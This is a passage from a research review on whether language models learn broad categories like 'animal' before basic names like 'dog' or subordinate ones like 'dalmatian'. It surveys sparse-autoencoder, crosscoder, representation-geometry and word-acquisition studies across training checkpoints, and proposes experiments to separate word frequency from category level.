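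This result does not show that models learn narrow categories before broad ones. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate each feature's complexity from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a single token, 2 meant synonyms or words of one class, and 5 meant varied contexts united by a theme. A feature for dog breeds and a feature for animals in general could both score 2 or 3. The correlation also concerns when features peak, and two features that peak at very different times may have started to form at the same time.

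According to the same study, before step 1,000 the models mostly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Word pairs alone can make "dog" and "cat" look alike, because the two words often have the same neighbors. This may be why probes find broad noun categories before many new features have formed.

After step 1,000, most features also pointed nearly at right angles to their earlier direction, and they continued to turn slowly for the rest of training. This rotation would help explain why Fedzechkina and colleagues found different expert neurons at successive checkpoints.

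In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder only on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and then applied it to 24 earlier ones. This is a serious problem because the autoencoder may miss features that existed only in earlier checkpoints. They gave the model exam questions and matched the features to nine subjects. Fewer than 3% of the features were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active by the end. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy appeared from the first steps, whereas those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

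An autoencoder trained at the end of a run detects each feature in its final direction. If the model already represented biology at step 5,000 but in another direction, the autoencoder would miss it. The share of active features also fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. The model seems unlikely to have forgotten and relearned so much so quickly. The dates probably show when activations came to resemble their final form, at least as much as when the model learned each subject.

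Physics and history are topics, and their features have labels such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Social Dynamics and Influence". Neither topic is a broader or narrower version of the other, so the order in which they appear doesn't show whether a model learns "animal" before "dog".

### Single words before concepts

A bilingual model provides the clearest account of features developing from single words to concepts. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, studied LLM-jp-3-1.8B, which was trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate autoencoder with 32,768 features at each of six checkpoints: steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. For each one, they read passages that activated the first 100 features and sorted these features into four groups:

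- token-level, if the feature responded only to one token, such as "cat"
- synonymy, if it responded to words with the same meaning, such as "cat" and its Japanese equivalent, *neko*
- semantic similarity, if it responded to related words, such as "cat" and "dog"
- uninterpretable

Most early features made no sense to human readers. Token-level features became more common towards the middle of training, followed by the two kinds of concept-level feature. At step 10,000, for instance, one feature responded to the English word "known". By the end of training, another responded to descriptions of a substance's colour, smell or state in either language.

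The trend is plausible, but the numbers are rough. With 100 features per checkpoint, a true share of 50% could easily be measured as anything from 40% to 60%. Each checkpoint is also about ten times further into training than the one before, so the timing is approximate.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a similar progression with a different method. They trained crosscoders on three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, taken after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. To find the features that mattered for grammar, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would weaken without each one. They then worked out how each feature's total effect was divided among the three checkpoints.

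| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0% | 18% | 82% |

The feature for plural nouns for people comes closest to a superordinate category, and it became important only after features for particular word endings and for "woman". However, Bayazit and colleagues selected features for their effect on verb agreement, which depends on whether a noun is plural. A feature for animals in general, whether singular or plural, would help little with that task, so it could have existed earlier without appearing in the results. The feature for "woman" also regained importance by the end of training, so the general features did not simply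 replace the specific ones.

The scale from token to concept measures how many different words a feature covers, which is different from a category's level. These findings therefore don't necessarily mean that models learn specific items before categories, the opposite of a coarse-to-fine order. The hypothetical features below show how word coverage and category level can vary independently.

| Feature responds to | Grade on Inaba and colleagues' scale | Closest category level |
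|---|---|---|
| Only "animal" | Token | Superordinate |
| Only "dog" | Token | Basic |
| Only "dalmatian" | Token | Subordinate |
| "Dog" and its Japanese equivalent | Synonymy | Basic |
| "Dalmatian", "poodle" and "beagle" | Semantic similarity | Basic |
| "Dog", "salmon" and "robin" | Semantic similarity | Superordinate |

Even if a model learned all its token-level features before any others, that would not show whether it learned to separate animals from vehicles before dogs from fish. A model can also recognize a word without knowing the category it names. Saxe and colleagues' linear network receives a distinct input for every item from the start, yet it still learns coarse distinctions before fine ones.

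Autoencoders may also favour features for single words over features for categories. Suppose the activation for "dog" combines a part shared by all animals with a part specific to dogs. An autoencoder could represent it with two features, one for animals and one for dogs, or with a single dog feature whose direction already includes the animal part. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features at a time, the single feature has an advantage, especially for a common word. The category would then be present in the activations without having a feature of its own.

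Bayazit and colleagues found features for "-ans" and "woman" in Pythia-1B after about one billion training tokens, or roughly step 500. By then, about half of He and colleagues' broad noun categories could already be decoded from the same model's unembedding vectors. The comparison is indirect because the two studies examined different parts of the model, but it suggests that the absence of a category feature is only weak evidence that a model has not learned the category.

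Researchers could check whether a model separates categories by comparing the directions of its token-level features. If the direction for "dog" is closer to the one for "salmon" than to the one for "car", the model has begun to separate animals from vehicles, whatever the features respond to. Researchers could then test narrower levels at the same checkpoints by repeating the comparison with "dog", "cat" and "salmon", and then with breeds of dog.

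The later growth in concept-level features is still unexplained. One possibility is that the shared parts of activations become larger compared with the parts specific to each word, so that a separate animal feature becomes worthwhile. In that case, the growth would show categories becoming more prominent some time after the model first learned them. Another possibility is that models learn many words individually before grouping them. GPT-2 did not appear to learn verbs this way, but those experiments did not test nouns.

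### Word senses and the shape of activations

Two other studies track the overall arrangement of activations during training without identifying particular categories. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) used 358 example sentences from WordNet for words with many senses, such as "break", "cut", "run" and "play", and for their synonyms. They recorded how OLMo 2 1B represented the word in each sentence, then compared checkpoints by how these representations joined into clusters as the distance allowed between neighbours increased.

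During the main stage of training, the arrangement tended to move away from that of the untrained model, but inconsistently from one checkpoint to the next. It settled in a later stage, when the developers gradually reduced the size of each training step to zero. These results concern whether a model separates meanings of one word, such as "run" in "run into town" and in a river that runs into the sea. Ashoff and Rodu did not use WordNet's links from narrower to broader meanings, but their method can compare a model with a reference structure, so researchers could in principle use those links as the reference.

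Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations make use of. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction *i*, the effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variation and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

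In both Pythia and OLMo 2 models, the effective rank went through three phases. It fell sharply at the start of training, then doubled or tripled, and later shrank as variation concentrated along the strongest directions. The model's predictions matched the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text most closely towards the end of the second phase. Answers to factual questions improved mainly in the third phase.

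Coarse-to-fine learning would produce the growth in the second phase. In the earlier example of eight animals and vehicles, a linear network's hidden activity has an effective rank of 1 when it has learned only the superordinate split, about 3 once it has learned the basic splits, and about 5.7 once it has learned the subordinate ones. But coarse-to-fine learning does not explain the later decline, and many other kinds of learning would also add directions. Li and colleagues measured activations at the last token of 15,000 passages of web text, so the new directions could just as well separate topics, grammatical contexts or common phrases as kinds of animal.

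## Predicting category words and naming things

Unlike these measurements, behavioural tests can show which word a model would choose for a dalmatian, because they use the probabilities that the model gives to words. These tests show that models learn common words much earlier than rare ones, and that fully trained models handle basic-level names better than broader ones.

### When a model learns a word

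Psychologists define the age at which children learn a word as the age when half of them say it, according to their parents. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, developed an equivalent measure for language models. They trained four models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tested them at about 200 points during training on 611 words from a standard inventory of children's early vocabulary.

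For each word, Chang and Bergen measured the models' surprisal at up to 512 places where the word occurs in text the models had not been trained on. Surprisal is −log₂ *P*(*w*), where *P*(*w*) is the probability the model gives to the word that occurs. It is 1 bit if that probability is a half and about 10 bits if it is one in a thousand. A word's average surprisal generally falls during training, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to this fall. They counted the word as acquired when the curve was halfway between the surprisal of random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word.

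Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models acquired words, but only about 1% of the variation in when children did. Children learn words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness had no significant effect on when the models learned words. Children learn short words earlier, whereas the models learned long words earlier, perhaps because short words tend to have more meanings. English-speaking children learn nouns before verbs and adjectives on average, while GPT-2 learned nouns later.

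Among nouns, frequency probably matters more to when children learn a word than these figures suggest. Words like "the" are very common but children say them late, which hides the effect of frequency among other words. In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of 225 Spanish nouns, a noun's frequency in speech to children had a correlation of −0.59 with the age at which children learn it. The nouns' surprisal in three fully trained models also correlated with that age, at 0.14 to 0.31, but added nothing once the analysis accounted for frequency and word length.

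Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million individual tokens through five training runs of a small GPT-2-style model. The models again learned common tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them later. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. Around step 1,000, their predictions most closely matched the frequencies of single words, and they later matched the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences.

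Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression in more than 1,400 checkpoints. They had produced 1,314 of these themselves by training models of three different architectures. They tried to predict the probability a model gives to a word from three quantities:

- how common the word is
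- how often it follows the few words before it in the training text
- how similar its meaning is to the meanings of the preceding words, according to separately trained word vectors

Together, these three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the log probabilities. That leaves little for category knowledge to explain in ordinary text, but sentences that name a category are a special case. Michaelov and colleagues counted sequences of up to five words. "A robin is a bird" has five words, so a model could complete it correctly just by having read it. In "a dalmatian is a kind of dog", the four words before "dog" are "is a kind of", which could also come before "car" in a sentence about a hatchback. Of the three quantities, only similarity of meaning could explain why a model prefers "dog" to "car" here. Similarity of meaning partly reflects categories, so the 98% figure does not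 show that models can name things without category knowledge.

### How frequency could put "dog" first

Frequency alone could lead a model to acquire "dog" before both "mammal" and "dalmatian". Suppose the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so random guessing gives each one a surprisal of 15.6 bits. The frequencies and lowest surprisals below are invented, and each name is a single token.

| Word | Frequency | Surprisal from frequency alone | Lowest surprisal reached | Surprisal at acquisition | Boost needed from context |
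|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 8 bits | 11.8 bits | 3 times |
| Mammal | 1 in 200,000 | 17.6 bits | 10 bits | 12.8 bits | 28 times |
| Dalmatian | 1 in 10 million | 23.3 bits | 12 bits | 13.8 bits | 700 times |

A model that has learned only how common each word is is already 60% of the way to acquiring "dog". To acquire the word, it must then use context to make "dog" about three times as probable where it occurs. For "mammal" and "dalmatian", learning the frequencies makes the model's predictions of these words worse than random guessing, because both are rarer than one in 50,000. The model must then use context to raise their probability much more, and it has far fewer examples to learn from.

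This calculation doesn't depend on categories, so three unrelated words with the same frequencies and lowest surprisals would give the same result. Frequency could also favour the superordinate level, since "animal" is probably more common in most text than "trout" or "otter". A basic-first order in word-learning curves would therefore be weak evidence that models find the basic level easier to learn.

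To separate frequency from level, researchers could time many names at each level and fit an equation such as

log₁₀(step) = *a* + *b* · log(frequency) + *c* · length + *L*

where *L* has a separate value for each category level. If *L* were lowest for basic-level names, models would be learning those names earlier than their frequency and length predict. The names would have to overlap in frequency, with some rare basic-level names and some common names at the other two levels. Otherwise the equation could not tell the effect of level from that of frequency.

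The study would also need many names, because the effect may be small. The co-occurrence theory's gap of about 20% between the superordinate and basic levels is only 0.08 on this logarithmic scale. Chang and Bergen's 611 words would not be enough, because they come from an inventory of children's early words, which is unlikely to contain many subordinate names.

Researchers could test this more clearly by replacing every "dog" in a training text with one of 1,000 invented words, chosen at random each time. Given the frequencies in the table, each invented word would mean the same as "dog" but be as rare as "dalmatian". If a model still learned the invented words before "dalmatian", the frequency of the name could not be the reason. This would not rule out every effect of frequency, because the model would still read about dogs in general far more often than about dalmatians.

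### Where a word does not belong

Chang and Bergen measured a word's surprisal only where that word occurs. A model would therefore do well on this measure if it gave "dog" a high probability in every sentence about a pet, including those where the text has "cat". Similarly, children who call every medium-sized animal a dog would pass a naming test that showed them only dogs.

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore also measured a word's surprisal in contexts where a different word comes next, since a model that has learned the word should assign it a low probability there. They defined nine measures by combining three sets of contexts (those where the word comes next, those where it does not, and both) with three ways of assessing the model. The first uses contexts from real text, the second uses contexts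 weighted by the model's own probabilities, and the third compares the model's predictions with those of a larger model.

One study trained small models on three datasets that resemble children's input to varying degrees. Different measures of word learning gave different learning curves for the same words. Some curves, including those from Chang and Bergen's measure, closely followed simple properties such as word frequency, while others were harder to predict. A few never settled enough to show reliably when a word was learned. No measure gave an order of acquisition that correlated strongly with children's, so training on text closer to children's input was not enough to make the models learn words in the order children do.

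Ficarra and colleagues did not compare category levels, but their approach suggests a way to do so with a single test word. Researchers could measure the probability of "dog" in contexts where the text has "cat" and in contexts where it has "car". A model that has learned only the broad distinction between animals and vehicles should assign "dog" a low probability in the "car" contexts but still a relatively high one in the "cat" contexts. The frequency of "dog" could not produce this difference, because the test word is the same in both. Researchers would still need to match the two sets of contexts for grammar and for obvious clues such as "drove".

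### Completing "a robin is a"

The most direct test of whether a model can name a category is to have it complete a sentence such as "a robin is a". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes how Allyson Ettinger gave this test to two fully trained BERT models, using nouns from a 1983 psychology experiment. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) report that fully trained models can supply hypernyms such as "bird" for "robin". The models do worse with plural nouns and uncommon pairs, and are more confident about typical members of a category.

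No study appears to have tracked results on this test across checkpoints for different category levels. The closest is *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* (2021), which tested BERT on commonsense statements. BERT increasingly preferred correct endings to control endings during training, and the probability of the correct endings reached an early peak at 50,000 steps.

The same study tested whether BERT used categories to connect these statements. At each checkpoint, it updated the model once on a batch of text containing a general statement. If BERT reasoned through categories, then learning that birds can fly, for example, should make it more likely to predict that a robin can fly. But by the end of training, the update raised the probability of the correct endings of the narrower statements no more than it did for the controls. For statements linking the two classes, such as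 "a robin is a bird", it raised the probability of the controls more throughout the second half of training.

Sobotka and colleagues did find that Pythia and OLMo 2 models extend properties to related things, but they trained their models on the invented facts for 5,000 steps. A single update may not be enough to show the effect. Neither study tested the names of categories at different levels.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, includes a test of hypernyms, but the test has been too hard to show when models learn hypernyms. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), all the models scored very close to chance, including large reference models trained on far more text. The organizers suggest that the models were either guessing or had biases that cancelled out across the test. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports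 that the test was again too hard for models of this size. Since other fully trained models can complete "a robin is a", the low scores may be due to the form of the test as much as to a lack of knowledge.

In the third BabyLM Challenge, a new rule required entrants to release checkpoints after every million words up to 10 million, then at wider intervals (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The organizers also added a test of whether models infer that a narrower concept inherits the properties of a broader one. Their published learning curves do not include this test, but other researchers could run it, or a sentence-completion test, on the released checkpoints.

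### Basic-level names in finished models

Tests of finished models can show which level the models handle best, but not the order in which they learned the levels. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* gave eight models lists of up to ten subordinate names, such as kinds of fir, that Italian speakers had produced. Each list appeared in a sentence saying that these things "are types of" some category. The researchers tried every possible category name in the sentence and took as the model's answer the name that made the sentence most probable, on average per token.

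The models were better at choosing basic-level names than superordinate names, even though they had more options to choose from. They chose the correct basic-level name from 187 options 84% to 98% of the time, and the correct superordinate name from 12 options 38% to 64% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 0.5% and 8% of the time, respectively.

The researchers suggest that the models had read subordinate names together with basic-level names more often than with superordinate ones. Many subordinate names also contain the basic-level name, so a model could pick the right answer by repeating a word from the list. For example, the Italian *abete di Natale* ("Christmas fir") contains *abete* ("fir") but not *pianta* ("plant"). The researchers do not report results with such names removed from the lists, which would show how much of the advantage comes from repetition.

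The superordinate categories were also harder to tell apart. They included both furniture and furnishing, and a lamp could reasonably belong to either. The study reports almost perfect scores for animals, kitchen items and vehicles but poor ones for furnishings, hobbies and stationery. If these scores are for the superordinate names, as seems likely, the models did well on the categories used as the main examples here. The low average would then be due more to a few awkward categories than to the superordinate level in general.

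The models never had to choose between names at different levels, such as "dog" and "animal", so being better at finding the right basic-level name does not show that they would use it when both names were correct. The lists may also have helped the models. Sobotka and colleagues found that when a prompt implied a different grouping from the one a model had learned, the model followed the prompt. A list of ten kinds of fir may therefore lead a model to group them as firs even if it would not otherwise do so.

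Sawyer and colleagues tested free naming in two models that describe images. They showed each model 50 photographs from each of 565 basic-level categories and asked it to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision's description contained the basic-level name for 60% of the photographs, and Molmo's for 52%.

Sawyer and colleagues took 50% as the lowest rate consistent with a basic-level preference. That threshold is questionable, because basic-level names can be the most common of the three levels with a much smaller share. The scoring also makes the rates hard to interpret. "A sports car" counts as basic-level because it contains "car", even though it names a subordinate category. A description that uses a synonym or misidentifies the object counts against the basic level. The rates are far below those of the adults Rosch and colleagues tested, who almost always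 wrote basic-level names, but different scoring could explain part of the gap.

The preference also depended on the instructions. When Sawyer and colleagues did not ask for brevity, the models wrote long descriptions that mixed levels and showed no clear preference. When they asked the models to answer as experts, the rate fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. Human experts also use more specific names in their own fields. But the instruction made the models first announce what kind of expert they were, which left fewer of the same 30 tokens for naming the object.

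Researchers could repeat either study on checkpoints if suitable ones existed. The results would be most useful if researchers recorded whether the model produced "animal", "dog" or "dalmatian" at each checkpoint, instead of only whether it produced the basic-level name.

### Comparisons with children's stages

Direct comparisons between models and children mostly concern grammar. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, and tested each one every 100 steps on 96 language tasks. They counted a task as learned when the model reached 90% of its final accuracy. The models learned to do 64 of the tasks better than chance, and learned those in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between models.

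They compared three of these tasks with stages in the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children: simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 models, the order matched the children's. This is weaker evidence than 48 independent tests would give, because all the models had the same design and training text. Three items can be ordered in only six ways, so a single consistent order would match the children's by chance one time in six. The models also seemed to handle relative clauses by relying on the nearest noun instead of the grammatical subject.

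Evanson and colleagues found that performance on 95% of the tasks began to improve within the first 300 training steps, including on those the models took longest to learn. The models learned the tasks in parallel, at different speeds. If category levels develop in the same way, a model could start learning the categories "animal" and "dog" at the same time, and only a measure of how quickly it improves on each would show an order.

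Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that word forms improve before word vectors settle, but this has little bearing on the order of category levels, because a model can prefer "books" to "book" without having learned what kind of thing a book is. Another of their tests does involve categories. They asked models to pick three very different words from lists of ten. One list included "cat", "dog", "fish", "bird", "animal", "chalk", "cheese" and "vegetable". A model using categories should avoid picking "cat", "dog" and "fish" together.

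There are 120 ways to choose three words from ten. Across 16 lists, Pythia and OLMo 3 both gave the ten most varied choices just under a tenth of the total probability at the end of training, close to the 8.3% expected if all choices were equally likely. These models had been trained only to continue text, so they may have failed because the test required following an instruction. Pythia's activations and predictions contain category information that this test did not reveal.

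### Encoding a category before naming it

Even with a suitable prompt, a model may not predict a category's name until long after a probe can detect the category. He et al. found such a delay for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B. Combining an activation from an early checkpoint with the unembedding vectors of another intermediate checkpoint did not remove the delay.

They did not test category names, but the same method would work. Let *h* be an early checkpoint's final activation after "a dalmatian is a kind of", and let *w* be the unembedding vector for each possible answer. The model prefers "dog" to "cat" if

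*h* · (*w*_dog − *w*_cat) > 0

Researchers could calculate this with the checkpoint's own vectors and again with the final ones from the end of training. If only the final vectors favoured "dog", the early activation would already contain information that distinguishes the two answers. Repeating the calculation with "animal" and "vehicle" would show whether the delay differs between levels. A similar test for dalmatians could use a description such as "a white dog with black spots", with "dalmatian" and "poodle" as the possible answers.

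The delay is likely to be longer for rare names. Each time a word occurs in the training text, training pulls its unembedding vector towards the activation that should predict it. When other words occur, training pushes the vector away from the activations that precede them. If "dalmatian" is a thousand times rarer than "dog", its vector is pulled a thousandth as often. The model's activations might already separate dalmatians from poodles, based on text about spots and curly coats, while the vector for "dalmatian" is still too poorly trained for the model to predict the name. Naming tests could therefore make the subordinate level appear to emerge much later than it does in the model's activations.
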